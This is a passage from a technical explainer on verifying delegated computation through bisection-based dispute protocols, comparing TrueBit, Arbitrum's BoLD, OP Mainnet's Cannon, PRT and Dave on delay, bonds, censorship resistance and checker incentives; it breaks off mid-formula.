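The amount of data needed for the leaf check depends on the size of the memory. If the program uses 4 GiB of memory, divided into 8-byte words, a membership proof has 29 hashes. A step with five memory accesses then needs about 4.6 kB of hashes. The referee can therefore settle a dispute over a trillion steps and 4 GiB of memory with less than 8 kB of data.

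Forty rounds can be slow if the parties have a long time to answer each query. The referee can save rounds by splitting the stretch into *k* parts instead of two. It asks each party for its hashes at the *k* − 1 points between the parts and keeps the first part where the parties agree on the start but not on the end. Such a part must exist, because the parties agree at the beginning of the whole stretch and disagree at its end. The dispute takes about log_k *T* rounds, which is log₂ *T* divided by log₂ *k*, but each party now sends *k* − 1 hashes per round. For a trillion steps:

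| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes from each party | Data from each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1.3 kB |
| 10 | 12 | 108 | 3.5 kB |
| 100 | 6 | 594 | 19 kB |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3,996 | 128 kB |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,999,998 | 64 MB |

If a round takes an hour, splitting the disputed range into ten parts instead of two shortens the search from 40 hours to 12, and each party sends only about 2 kB more. Going from 1,000 parts to a million saves two more hours but requires 500 times as much data.

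TrueBit reduces the data exchanged by having only one party send hashes. The other party, the challenger, replies with the number of the first hash it disputes, which takes only a few bits. The protocol is still sound. If the first party is wrong, an honest challenger picks a part with a correct start and a false end, so the search reaches a step that the first party can't justify. An honest first party can justify any step the challenger chooses.

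The structure of a computation sometimes allows a much faster search. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, where each entry of the result is a sum of *n* products. The challenger names one entry it disputes and sends the running totals of that sum. The referee checks that the totals start at zero and that the last one differs from the entry the first party claimed. The first party wins if it can then point to a total that does not equal the previous total plus the next product. Otherwise, the challenger wins. For *n* = 1,000, the referee does only one of the billion multiplications in the full calculation.

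A dispute requires far more computation from the parties than from the referee. No party can store a trillion full states, so each has to recompute the ones the referee asks for. If a party started from the beginning every time, it might have to rerun most of the program for each query. Nehab and Teixeira have each party keep a copy of the state at the start of the disputed stretch and continue from there. The first query then takes *T*/2 steps, the second *T*/4, and so on, for a total of at most *T*, so each party runs the program about once more. It also hashes its whole state once per round.

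*Specular* (2022), a design for blockchain disputes, describes the overhead of a disagreement as *polylogarithmic* in the size of the computation, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. This is true for the referee, but not for parties that have to rerun the program.

Splitting into more parts does not increase the number of steps a party reruns, as long as the party keeps all the states from one round until the referee chooses a part. But keeping 99 states of 4 GiB each takes nearly 400 GiB, and the party must hash 594 states over the whole dispute instead of 40.

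A party can also save copies of the state during the original run. If it saves one every billion steps, it can answer the first round of a 1,000-way search without rerunning anything. The remaining rounds cover only a billion steps, so the party reruns at most a thousandth of the program. Developers who train neural networks already save such copies, called checkpoints.

Hashing large states can take longer than running the program. Nehab and Teixeira tested this with a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households inside an emulated Linux computer. The run of about 10.2 billion instructions took 109 seconds without hashing and 250 seconds when the emulator hashed the state every 16.8 million instructions, which is about 611 hashes at roughly 0.23 seconds each. Their protocol needs these hashes before any dispute begins. Under plain bisection, each party would hash only the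 final state if nobody disagreed. In a dispute, each party would compute about 34 hashes, which would take about 8 seconds at the same rate.

### Quin, a prototype for Windows programs

Canetti and colleagues first set out their protocol for *Turing machines*. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time. One step can change only the square under the head, the head's position and the machine's internal state, so the leaf check is small. In TrueBit's version, a party opens these values and the two neighboring squares for the states before and after the disputed step.

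Canetti and colleagues adapted the protocol from Turing machines to x86, the family of processors used in most Windows computers. Their prototype, Quin, works on ordinary Windows executables. It keeps the program's memory in a Merkle tree, and the client acts as referee. If the servers report runs of different lengths, the client bases its first midpoint on the shorter one. Canetti and colleagues tested Quin in the cloud with several settings and concluded that it was efficient for both the servers and the client.

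Van den Hooff and colleagues identify a limitation of Quin. An x86 program can read or change any part of its memory at any time, so even a small change to the input can alter the whole trace. The servers then have to rerun the program from the beginning. This is a serious drawback for calculations over a growing record such as the list of all Bitcoin transactions, which gets a new block about every ten minutes.

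VerSum avoids the full rerun by accepting only *purely functional* programs, in which a function's result depends on nothing but its arguments. Instead of states, each server records the function calls and their results. For a small program that calculates F(3), the record looks like this:

```
F(x) = G(x) + H(x)     G(x) = 2 · H(2x)     H(x) = x + 1

1  F(3) starts
2  G(3) starts
3  H(6) starts
4  H(6) gives 7
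5  G(3) gives 14
6  H(3) starts
7  H(3) gives 4
8  F(3) gives 18
```

If two servers agree on the first four lines but not on the fifth, the client runs G(3) itself. It takes the value of H(6), which is 7, from line 4 instead of calculating it, and doubles it to get 14. A leaf check therefore never repeats work that both servers already agree on. If a later calculation needs G(3) again, a server can copy lines 2 to 5 from the old record. Programmers can't use global variables, and the servers need a lot of storage. A VerSum server created about 365 GB of hashed data to work out which transactions in 14 GB of Bitcoin blocks were still unspent.

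## Dispute resolution on blockchains: a contract as referee

Refereed delegation needs a referee that all the parties accept, and strangers on the internet have trouble finding one. A blockchain can fill this role. It is a public record of transactions, kept in identical copies by many independent computers, which add new transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum's record also contains *smart contracts*, programs that all of its computers run whenever a transaction calls them. A contract can act as a referee that no single person controls. Everything the parties send it is public, so nobody can later deny having posted a hash. It can also enforce deadlines, hold deposits from the parties, called bonds, and pay them out according to its verdict.

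A contract on Ethereum computes slowly. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, measured 1.7 million SHA-256 hashes per second on a five-year-old laptop and estimated the capacity of the whole Ethereum network at about 1,600 per second. Every computer in the network repeats every transaction, so adding computers does not add capacity.

Letting each block contain more computation would be dangerous because of the *Verifier's Dilemma*. Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that the computer that adds a transaction to the record earns a fee, while all the others are supposed to check it for free. If checking takes long, those who do it fall behind in the race to add the next block, and those who skip it may let invalid transactions in. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this problem for temporarily disrupting the Bitcoin network in July 2015. Ethereum has since replaced the race with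 a random choice of who adds the next block, but it still caps the computation in each block, measured in *gas*. Within this cap, a contract can run one step of a disputed program and check some hashes, but it can't run the whole program.

### Optimistic rollups

Most disputes of this kind concern *optimistic rollups*, which are blockchains that use a contract on Ethereum as their referee. A rollup's operator runs users' transactions on ordinary servers and posts the transaction data to Ethereum. A party called the proposer posts a *state root*, a hash of all the resulting balances and other data. The contract requires no proof that the state root is correct, and accepts it unless someone successfully challenges it within a set time, the *challenge window*. In a *validity rollup*, every batch of transactions comes with a cryptographic proof, which the contract checks immediately. *Unaligned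 Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann et al., 2025) estimates that rollups of both kinds hold more than $55 billion and process over 250 transactions per second, compared with Ethereum's 15.

The contract on Ethereum holds the users' money and pays out withdrawals according to the accepted state root, so an attacker who got a false root accepted could withdraw everyone's deposits.

### One dispute from claim to payout

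OP Mainnet is a large optimistic rollup developed by the Optimism project. *OP Mainnet*, a page on the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, describes the rollup's rules after an upgrade on September 24, 2026. Anyone can post a state root by putting up a bond of 0.08 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and anyone can challenge it.

The two sides then take turns, and each move consists of a single hash. A party that disagrees with the latest hash *attacks* it by posting its own hash for the middle of the disputed stretch before that point. A party that agrees with the latest hash *defends* it by posting its hash for the middle of the stretch after it. The program that finds the largest of 16 numbers shows how this works. Suppose that party B, which overlooked the 88 at step 11, posts the false result and party A challenges it:

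| Move | Party | Hash posted | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B | h(16, 76) | A disagrees |
| Attack | A | h(8, 52) | B agrees, so the error lies after step 8 |
| Defend | B | h(12, 71) | A disagrees, so it lies between 8 and 12 |
| Attack | A | h(10, 60) | B agrees, so it lies between 10 and 12 |
| Defend | B | h(11, 60) | A disagrees, so only step 11 is left |

A now sends the contract the data for step 11. The contract runs the step from h(10, 60), gets h(11, 88), and rejects B's last hash. The search ends at the same step as when a referee questioned both parties about every state, but it takes five hashes instead of ten.

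A dispute on OP Mainnet can go through 73 levels. The first 30 or so narrow it to a single block of the rollup, and the rest narrow it to one processor instruction within that block. According to Optimism, the parties don't have to trace individual instructions until they have found the disputed block. Every move requires a bond about 9.5% larger than the last. If a dispute reaches the last level, the bonds add up to 691 ETH, with each side putting up roughly half.

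Each side has a clock that starts at three and a half days and runs only during its turn, as in chess. If it runs out, the opponent's last move stands. Several people can play on the same side, so an honest party may take over after a dishonest one has deliberately run down the clock. The contract therefore tops up a clock that has almost run out, usually to three hours. Over a full-length dispute, these extensions can add up to ten days and three hours. Users don't have to wait for the outcome because they can withdraw their money using a later state root that nobody has disputed.

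The winners receive the losers' entire stake, so a dishonest proposer can challenge itself from a second account and get its own bond back (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025, *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*). In the original Arbitrum protocol, the winner gets only half of the loser's deposit and the other half goes to the operators of the blockchain that acts as referee, so a staged dispute always costs something.

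A challenger might also lose on purpose so that a false claim seems to have survived a test. Kalodner and colleagues prevent this by discarding every claim that someone challenges, even if its author wins. The author then has to submit it again, which gives honest parties another chance to object. On OP Mainnet, an honest party can instead join the dispute and answer the false claim.

### Machines designed for the leaf check

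The parties also have to agree on the machine whose instructions they will dispute. Canetti and colleagues used x86 for their Windows prototype, but Teutsch and Reitwießner considered it far too complicated for TrueBit. Each party and the contract would need its own simulation of the processor, and even a slight difference between two simulations could cost an honest party its deposit. Teutsch and Reitwießner first chose Lanai, a simpler processor design from Google, but dropped it because it was still complex, Google controlled the code, and development seemed to have slowed.

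TrueBit then moved to WebAssembly, an instruction set that web browsers run. Teutsch and Reitwießner wanted the computation and data for each step to fit in one Ethereum transaction. Some WebAssembly instructions do too much for that, so TrueBit divides each instruction into smaller steps, each of which uses only one variable-sized data structure. A contract called the *stepper* performs the leaf check. As long as nobody disagrees, the parties can run the original C, C++ or Rust program at full speed on their own hardware.

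Kalodner and colleagues designed a new machine for Arbitrum so that a one-step proof would always be small. It differs from an ordinary computer mainly in having no large memory with numbered addresses. It stores data in *tuples*, lists of up to eight values that can themselves be tuples, and a single instruction opens only one tuple. To find one word among a billion, a program has to go down through ten levels of tuples, with separate instructions for each level. This makes the trace longer, but a trace ten times as long adds only three or four rounds to the bisection. In a machine with ordinary memory, the leaf check would need a membership proof of 30 hashes for that word.

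The machine also keeps its remaining instructions in a stack with the next one on top, so the referee doesn't need a membership proof to find out which instruction to run. For an addition, the party reveals that instruction, the two numbers and a few hashes that stand for everything else. *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution* reports that a one-step proof is under 500 bytes, and usually around 200.

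Optimism's machine, Cannon, copies the MIPS64 processor design, so developers can compile ordinary code for it. In a dispute, Cannon runs kona-client, a Rust program that recomputes the rollup's state from the data on Ethereum. The parties run the whole program on Cannon's emulator, and Cannon's contract on Ethereum, MIPS64.sol, runs only the disputed instruction. The emulator and the contract must behave identically.

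According to Optimism, a party has to send the contract 188 bytes about the machine as a whole and 298 bytes about the active thread (one of several sequences of instructions that take turns). It also sends a hash for the other threads and one or two membership proofs of 1,920 bytes each. The first membership proof is for the instruction, and the second is for any value in memory that the instruction reads or changes. These proofs are long because the Merkle tree has 59 levels, enough to cover every address a 64-bit processor can use. A one-step proof takes up to about 4.4 kB in total. MIPS64.sol returns the hash of the new state to a separate contract that runs the dispute.

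Some instructions read outside data, such as a transaction that a user sent to the rollup. The program fetches this data by its hash. If the disputed instruction reads such data, a party first has to post it in another contract, where MIPS64.sol can look it up.

Ordinary programs can also behave differently from run to run because of timing. Optimism's *Multithreaded Cannon Fault Proof Virtual Machine* prevents this. Cannon runs one thread at a time in a fixed order and switches threads after 100,000 instructions if the current one hasn't paused. Its clock counts instructions instead of real time, with ten million instructions equal to one second.

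Rounding is less of a problem for these machines than for a GPU because they run one instruction at a time, so all honest parties add the same numbers in the same order. Each operation still has to round the same way everywhere, including in an Ethereum contract, which has only integer arithmetic and would have to imitate floating-point operations. The 2018 Arbitrum prototype had 64-bit floating-point numbers that follow the IEEE standard, which specifies how basic operations round. Kalodner and colleagues noted that the machine could do without them and use only integers and tuples. WebAssembly also has floating-point instructions, and TrueBit requires every run to take exactly the same steps on any hardware. Cannon avoids the issue because its threads have no floating-point registers and the contract rejects any instruction it doesn't support. Programs that need fractions have to calculate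 them with integer instructions. This is slow, but a ledger rarely needs fractions because it can count money in whole units.

### Why everyone needs the data

An honest party can win a dispute only if it can compute the correct trace, which requires all of the program's input. Suppose a proposer posts a false state root and withholds the transactions behind it. Nobody else can compute the correct root, so a challenger could not answer the bisection moves or build a one-step proof, and it would lose its bond. The contract couldn't resolve this by assigning fault, because it can't determine whether the proposer withheld the data or the challenger is falsely claiming not to have received it.

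Optimistic rollups therefore publish all their transaction data on Ethereum. OP Mainnet mostly uses *blobs*, a cheap form of storage that Ethereum's computers keep only for a limited time. L2BEAT judges that this is long enough for a dispute. A validity rollup can publish less, because its proof shows that the new state is correct even if the transactions stay private. Plasma, an earlier design, kept the data off Ethereum. Kalodner and colleagues point out that its users couldn't count on getting the data they needed for a challenge, so they had to withdraw their money if anything went wrong.

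In TrueBit, the data can be stored elsewhere as long as it is public and its Merkle root is on Ethereum. The original Arbitrum protocol keeps both program and data private. Whoever creates a contract names a group of *managers*, who have the data and are the only ones who can challenge a claim. If all the managers sign a result, the referee accepts it without a challenge window. Because of this privacy, outsiders have to trust that at least one manager is honest.

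Publishing everything creates a different weakness, because the space for data is limited. Chaliasos and colleagues calculated that an attacker could spend less than 2 ETH to fill this space with junk and block most rollups for up to half an hour. The attack delays transactions but does not get a false result accepted. The rollup teams have since taken measures against it.

### Why the window lasts about a week

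The window is a week long, far longer than it takes to run the program again, because an attacker might keep an honest party's moves off the blockchain until that party's time runs out. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed that this would not happen on Ethereum, since it is hard to tell what a transaction will do without running it. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) take the threat more seriously in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*.

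An attacker who controls enough of the money that secures Ethereum can decide which blocks the network accepts. Berger and colleagues report that Ethereum's users and developers widely believe they would respond to such an attack within seven days by changing the rules and continuing with a new version of the chain. The major optimistic rollups chose challenge windows of about a week for this reason. The length is therefore an unproven estimate of how quickly people would organize.

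The week has to cover the whole dispute. If every move had its own one-week deadline, 73 moves could take more than a year. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) therefore assumes that an attacker has one week of censorship in total, which it can use all at once or in pieces. Chess clocks fit this assumption because a party can use its time on whichever moves need it. On OP Mainnet, though, each side has only half of the seven days, so three and a half days of complete censorship could be enough to defeat an honest party.

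Berger and colleagues study a cheaper attack, in which the attacker bribes whoever is about to add the next block to leave out the honest party's transaction. They model it as a game between an attacker with budget *A* and a defender with budget *D*. There are *T* blocks in the window, and the defender has to get *N* moves into them, at most one per block. For each block, the defender offers a payment for including its move. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. Whoever wins the block pays what they offered. The attacker can be sure of winning the game exactly when

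```
A ≥ (T − N + 1) / N · D
```

To see why, suppose the defender offers *D*/*N* every time. The attacker must then keep the defender out of *T* − *N* + 1 blocks and pay *D*/*N* for each, so a budget smaller than the formula's is not enough. An attacker with that much can match every offer up to *D*/*N*, and the defender can't afford *N* higher ones. The defender has the advantage because it needs only a few blocks, while the attacker has to win nearly all of them.

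Berger and colleagues apply this to Arbitrum's current dispute protocol, BoLD. A week has about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party needs at most about 60 moves. They assume the attacker is willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal. The defender then needs about $12 million, or $200,000 per move. With 12 moves instead of 60, the formula gives $2.4 million.

About 2% of block proposers use standard software that takes the transactions with the highest fees. To keep the defender out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the whole block with its own, better-paying transactions, which costs around 60 times as much as the defender's offer. This reduces the budget the defender needs to $5.6 million. That budget would fall below $1 million if each member of a committee of about 20 could force a transaction into a block, as a proposed change to Ethereum would allow, because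 the attacker would have to bribe all of them.

The model leaves out part of Ethereum's fee system and doesn't cover an attacker who opens several disputes at once to force the defender to make more moves. Even so, it shows that the one honest party the protocol assumes also needs access to millions of dollars if a wealthy attacker bribes block proposers.

### Open disputes in late 2026

Both of the largest optimistic systems described here now let anyone take part in disputes. Optimism announced open disputes for its software on June 10, 2024, and Arbitrum has used BoLD since February 12, 2025. It is unclear whether a dispute over real money on OP Mainnet has ever come down to a one-step proof, and L2BEAT's description of its dispute system mentions no such case. Disputes should be rare anyway, because a party that knows it will lose its bond has little reason to start one. If they are rare,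 confidence in the leaf check rests largely on testing and code reviews. Arbitrum's list of *Security audit reports* includes a September 2026 review of a "soundness guard" for one-step proofs by the security firm Trail of Bits.

Developers have found weaknesses in both the machines and the programs they run. The first version of Cannon ignored operating system requests it didn't recognize and continued as if they had succeeded. The current version stops when it receives one, so that unexpected behavior can't go unnoticed. L2BEAT also warns that an attacker could try to exhaust an honest party's resources on OP Mainnet, because the contract lets players post false midpoints even under a correct claim.

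Bisection can't catch a bug in the program itself. Every honest party that runs the program will get the same wrong result, and the leaf check would confirm it because every step follows the program correctly. In December 2025, developers found such a bug in Kona, the software behind kona-client, which another rollup, BOB, also used. L2BEAT reports that they had to update BOB's proof system and settle one state root by hand.

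Someone therefore needs the power to intervene. On OP Mainnet, the Optimism Foundation and an elected Security Council can together replace any of the contracts without delay or advance notice, if ten of the council's 13 members sign. The foundation can also pause withdrawals for up to three months, and the council can lift or extend the pause. These powers let the two bodies repair a faulty referee, but users then depend on them as well as on one honest challenger.

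### Cryptographic proofs in place of bisection

Kalodner and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a party could prove the last step cryptographically instead of letting the referee run it, so that the party would not have to reveal any values from the program's memory. Proving the entire run was not feasible at the time.

Nehab and colleagues use a cryptographic proof at the same point in their protocol, Dave, but for a different reason. The parties in Dave commit to the whole trace before the dispute starts, and hashing the state after every instruction would take too long. They therefore group many instructions into one large step and hash the state only between steps. Such a step is too large to rerun on Ethereum, so a party proves the disputed step instead, and the rest of the computation needs no proof.

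Other systems have dropped bisection. In Kailua and OP Succinct Lite, a single proof settles the dispute, and nobody has to produce one unless there is a challenge. Teixeira and a co-author list Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH as projects that have adopted this approach. One advantage is that an honest party has to get only one move onto the blockchain. With *N* = 1 in Berger and colleagues' formula, the defender's budget falls from $12 million to $200,000. The window must still be long, because an attacker who controls which blocks the network accepts can keep out one move as easily as 60.

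Some rollups have also moved back from cryptographic proofs. BOB stopped using Kailua on September 16, 2026 and returned to a *permissioned* dispute system, in which only approved parties can take part. Phala had used a validity proof for every state root. It switched to a permissioned system on January 20, 2026, but L2BEAT records that it went back to validity proofs two weeks later.

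## Many challengers, delay and the incentive to check

An honest party can't lose a dispute on the facts, but it can run out of time or money. If anyone may post a result, an attacker can post false ones from as many accounts as it can pay for, and the honest party has to refute them all.

### A thousand false claims

Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 different false results and an honest party posts the correct one. Suppose also that every dispute takes a week, because the losing side lets its clock run out. The outcome depends on how the referee schedules the disputes:

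| Schedule | Disputes the honest party fights | At the same time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 weeks |
| All at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 week |
| Knockout tournament | 10 | 1 | 10 weeks |

A thousand weeks is about 19 years, and users of a rollup couldn't rely on the disputed result until then. Running all the disputes at once saves time, but the honest party needs enough hardware and money for 1,000 of them. If it misses a deadline, a false claim survives. In a knockout tournament, the referee pairs up the 1,001 claims and drops the loser of each match. After ten rounds one claim is left, and most of the false ones have eliminated each other.

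The knockout has a flaw, though, if each party commits only to its final state. An attacker can post the correct result from one of its accounts and then lose on purpose. For the program that finds the largest of 16 numbers, the attacker posts h(16, 88), as the honest party did, and the referee pairs the attacker with an account that posted h(16, 76). When the referee asks for the state after 8 steps, the attacker sends a made-up hash. The search ends at a step that the attacker can't justify, and the referee throws out the correct result.

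The honest party therefore can't let a stranger defend its result. The referee can't have the two dispute each other either, because they claim the same final state. If it puts them on one team, they may disagree about the states in between. Nehab and Teixeira point out that colluding parties could then, in the worst case, force an honest one to justify every step of the program, which would save the referee no work over running the program itself.

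Arbitrum's first live dispute protocol had a similar weakness. Each party could fight only one dispute at a time, and a dispute could take two weeks if both sides used all their allotted time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which one account posts a false result and the attacker's other accounts post the correct one. The other accounts then lose to the first one by one, as slowly as possible. With *N* accounts, the attacker can cause a delay of roughly 2*N* weeks at the price of *N* bonds. Because of this attack, Arbitrum let only approved parties take part until it replaced the protocol.

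### Committing to the whole history

To solve this, each party commits to its entire trace before the dispute starts. It builds a Merkle tree whose leaves are the state hashes after each step, in order, and posts the root, which is called a *history commitment*. A membership proof for the last leaf shows which result the history leads to.

In the example, the tree has 16 leaves. The referee asks each side for the two hashes directly below its root and checks that they produce the root. The two sides' hashes for steps 1 to 8 match, so the referee moves to the hashes for steps 9 to 16. One level down, the hashes for steps 9 to 12 differ. Below those, the hashes for steps 9 and 10 match, which leaves steps 11 and 12. The leaves for step 11 differ, so the referee runs that step.

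Only one pair of hashes fits each root, so a saboteur that has posted the correct history can no longer send a false midpoint. It can only stay silent, and then any honest party can answer in its place. Everyone who ran the program correctly has the same tree, so honest parties don't need to know or trust each other. If the saboteur instead posts a false history that ends in the correct result, its root is different, and the referee treats it as one more false claim. Disputes are between claims rather than parties, so the honest side has to post the correct history only once.

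### Tournaments inside tournaments

History commitments make the knockout safe, and Nehab and Teixeira built their protocol, Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT), on them. They tested it on their electricity-billing program with one honest party and 300 dishonest ones. Some cheaters altered a household's data, and others changed the final bill. The honest party won after nine rounds. The tournament took 128 minutes with all 301 parties on one 48-core machine, and Nehab and Teixeira estimate that it would take about 72 minutes if each party had its own processor core.

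The protocol uses four stages because hashing the state after every instruction would have taken far too long. In the first stage, each history contains one hash for every 16.8 million instructions. When a match has narrowed the disagreement to one such stretch, the parties post a finer history of it, with a hash every 16,384 instructions. The third stage has a hash every 128 instructions, and the fourth has one for every instruction. Parties that agreed on the coarse history may post different finer ones, so each match can open a new tournament inside the first.

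This multiplies the delay. Nehab and Teixeira did not consider censorship, so Alvarez and colleagues, who developed a rival protocol, added one-week clocks to the design. They then calculated how long an attacker could prolong a dispute. A tournament with four false claims takes three rounds. With three stages, each round can contain a whole tournament, so the total is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weeks, even if the attacker censors nobody. They estimate the attacker would need fewer than 80 bonds. By the same formula, 1,000 false claims would take ten weeks with one stage and 100 weeks with two.

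### Fighting every claim at once

In BoLD, the protocol Arbitrum now uses, the honest side answers every false claim at the same time instead of in rounds, and it needs only one correct claim to do so.

When two claims conflict, their defenders split each one in half, then keep splitting the halves that conflict. Every claim and every half has a timer that runs only while it has no rival. A claim's total is the time on its own timer plus the smaller of its two halves' totals, which the contract calculates in the same way. A false claim always has a false half, and the honest party stops that half's timer by posting the correct version. The attacker can also post rivals to the correct halves, but repeated splitting narrows each dispute to a single step, where the false version fails the leaf check. The correct claim's total therefore keeps growing, and the contract accepts the claim once that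 total passes a little over one challenge window.

The whole dispute takes at most two challenge windows, however many false claims there are. With one-week windows, that is about two weeks, or about one week if the attacker doesn't censor anybody.

The disadvantage is that the honest side's transaction fees grow in proportion to the number of false claims. The attacker's forfeited bonds can cover these fees afterwards, but the honest side has to pay them first. Like PRT, BoLD needs several levels of detail, three in Arbitrum's version, and the honest side may have to post more bonds at the lower levels. Alvarez and colleagues report that realistic settings can force an attacker to spend ten times as much as the honest side. An attacker with more than ten times as much money could still exhaust the honest side's funds.

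### Short rounds and repeated losses

Dave returns to rounds but shortens them to 18 hours. In each round, the contract puts the claims into groups of four, and each claim plays the other three at the same time. A claim that fails to beat its whole group gets a mark against it but stays in the tournament, because an attacker may have kept its defenders' moves off the blockchain. To make the honest claim lose a round, the attacker has to block those moves for at least eight hours. The contract eliminates a claim after 21 marks, because giving the honest claim that many would take 168 hours of censorship, the full week that Nehab and colleagues allow for.

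The contract always groups claims with similar numbers of marks. Otherwise, an attacker could sacrifice half of its accounts to keep the other half free of marks, then do the same with the remaining accounts, and prolong the dispute for months.

With 1,000 false claims, Dave takes between 27 and 30 days. With about a million, it takes 35 days, or 50 if the attacker uses its whole week of censorship. The 50-day figure exceeds the two to five weeks that Nehab and colleagues give as the usual range. These figures hold only if the attacker has no better strategy than the one they found. A computer search over cases with up to 4,096 claims found none, but they have not proved that none exists. They have proved that a million claims take at most about 312 rounds, or 234 days.

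### What an attack costs each side

The three papers describe their own protocols as follows:

| Protocol | Worst-case delay | Honest side's bond | Honest side's hardware | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | Rounds grow with the logarithm of the number of claims, without censorship | None specified | Enough for one match at a time | Its own fees and computing |
| BoLD | Two challenge windows | One at the top level, more at lower levels if attacked | Enough for all disputes at once | Ten times the honest side's, with suitable settings |
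| Dave | Two to five weeks | 3 ETH | Enough for three matches at a time, each with a cryptographic proof of one large step | 3 ETH per false claim |

Nehab and colleagues also compare what the honest side would need against an attacker willing to lose 3 million ETH:

| Protocol | Bond | Other expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| PRT with one stage | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
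| BoLD with one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

Dave's designers made this comparison, but the pattern agrees with what Alvarez and colleagues say about their own protocol, BoLD. BoLD is fast because the honest side matches the attacker's spending at a fixed ratio, which is 1 to 6.5 in the last row. PRT and Dave are slower but cheap enough for one person to defend. An attack of this size would be extraordinary, though Nehab and colleagues note that BoLD was protecting almost twice as much money at the time. They also estimate a ratio of about 1 to 2 for Optimism's protocol, because every move there needs a bond.

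With *progressive* funding, a defender doesn't need much money at the start. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a dispute protocol for moving bitcoin between blockchains, competing claims first eliminate each other in a knockout. The surviving claim's defender then faces all its challengers, in rounds that can double in size. The defender pays for each round with the bonds won in the previous one, so the starting capital doesn't depend on the number of challengers. If the first round has one dispute and each round doubles, facing 1,000 challengers takes ten rounds. But the last round would contain almost 500 simultaneous disputes, and the defender needs enough hardware to handle them.

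### Why nobody may be checking

All these protocols assume that an honest party takes part. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of being that party on Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main chain. Running a node costs about $1 an hour. The bond of 3,600 ETH is worth about $9.8 million, and locking it up costs another $56 an hour in lost interest at 5% a year. This leads to the rollup version of the verifier's dilemma: a party earns nothing for checking as long as every posted result is correct, so it may stop, and if everyone stops, fraud becomes profitable.

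Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *F* the penalty and *p* the probability that someone detects the fraud. Cheating doesn't pay if

```
p · F > G
```

Suppose a provider can save $10 by making up a result instead of running a job, and has deposited $1,000. The chance of detection must be more than 1% for cheating to lose money on average.

Unlike a lazy provider, a thief gets nothing if someone catches it in time, so the condition is the slightly weaker *p* · *F* > (1 − *p*) · *G*. But if the thief could take $10 billion and would lose a bond of $9.8 million, the probability of detection must still be more than 99.9%. The bond does little to deter theft on that scale, and safety depends on someone checking every result.

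The formula treats *p* as fixed, but *p* depends on whether checking pays. Suppose a checker has to spend $10 to run the provider's job again, and gets the $1,000 deposit if the result is false. Checking then pays only if more than 1% of results are false. If the provider never cheats, the checker stops checking, and the provider then starts cheating. The two are in balance when the provider cheats on 1% of jobs and the checker checks 1%, so 99% of false results go unnoticed. A $10,000 deposit reduces both rates to 0.1%, but no deposit reduces them to zero.

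This calculation also assumes that the referee never penalizes an honest party, which is harder to ensure if honest runs can differ through rounding.

### Forced errors and random audits

TrueBit gives checkers an incentive by occasionally requiring the party that solved a task to post a wrong answer. Anyone who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell these forced errors from real ones, so they have a reason to look even if nobody cheats. If one task in 1,000 has a forced error and a check costs $10, the jackpot must be more than $10,000 for checking to be profitable. Customers would have to pay over $10 per task to fund it, about the price of running every task a second time.

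A checker might try to claim several shares of the jackpot under different names. Teutsch and Reitwießner prevented this by paying each of *k* accounts the jackpot divided by 2^(*k* − 1). Two accounts together get as much as one would, and three get less. But honest checkers' pay falls just as fast. If ten of them report the same error, each gets 1/512 of the jackpot, or about $20. With one forced error per 1,000 tasks, that averages 2 cents per check. A party that convincingly threatens to enter with ten accounts could drive everyone else away and then ignore real errors. A solver could also tip off a friend, who would collect the jackpot without checking.

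Random audits are simpler. A client with occasional access to a trusted computer reruns a random sample of jobs, chosen after the results are in. With the $1,000 deposit, auditing slightly more than 1% of jobs is enough to deter cheating, and adds about 10 cents to the price of each job. But a contract on Ethereum can't run the program even once. For a rollup, where a theft could be worth a thousand times the bond, the client would have to audit nearly every job. A client that hires auditors also needs a way to check that they did the work.

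### Paying two parties to keep each other honest

The Minimal Refereed Mechanism, which Kong and colleagues proposed in 2019, assumes only that each of its two parties wants to earn as much as possible, not that either is honest. In a made-up example, running the program costs $10. If the parties report the same result, each gets $15. If they differ, a referee settles the dispute, the winner gets $40 and the loser pays $50.

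Two lazy parties that both report 0 earn $15 each. Either could instead run the program and win the dispute, earning $30 after costs. Against an honest opponent, running the program earns $5, and reporting a false result loses $50. Both parties therefore do best by running the program, so their results agree and the referee has no dispute to settle. In Kong and colleagues' mechanism, the referee's time and memory only need to grow with log *S* + log *T* for a program that uses *S* memory and runs for *T* steps. The parties do about log *S* times as much work as the program.

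However, the client always pays for two runs, and the scheme works only if the parties can't make a binding deal. In the example, two parties that agree to report 0 earn $30 between them, compared with $10 if both do the work. A side contract that fines whoever breaks the agreement would keep them to it, and a single operator behind both accounts wouldn't need one.

### Paying for proof of attention

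In an *attention test*, a node earns money by proving that it ran the program, whether or not it ever challenges a result. The proof depends on values from the run and on the node's own key, so one node can't submit another's proof. A lottery decides which proofs win. But an operator can run the program once and register many identities, and the rollup then pays that one checker as if it were several independent ones.

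Anchuri and colleagues, who work at Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, calculated how many independent operators such a scheme can support. Let *c* be the cost of running a node and *d* the extra cost of each identity. Suppose all identities share a fixed reward *R* equally, and *A* operators have one identity each. Then two conditions must hold:

```
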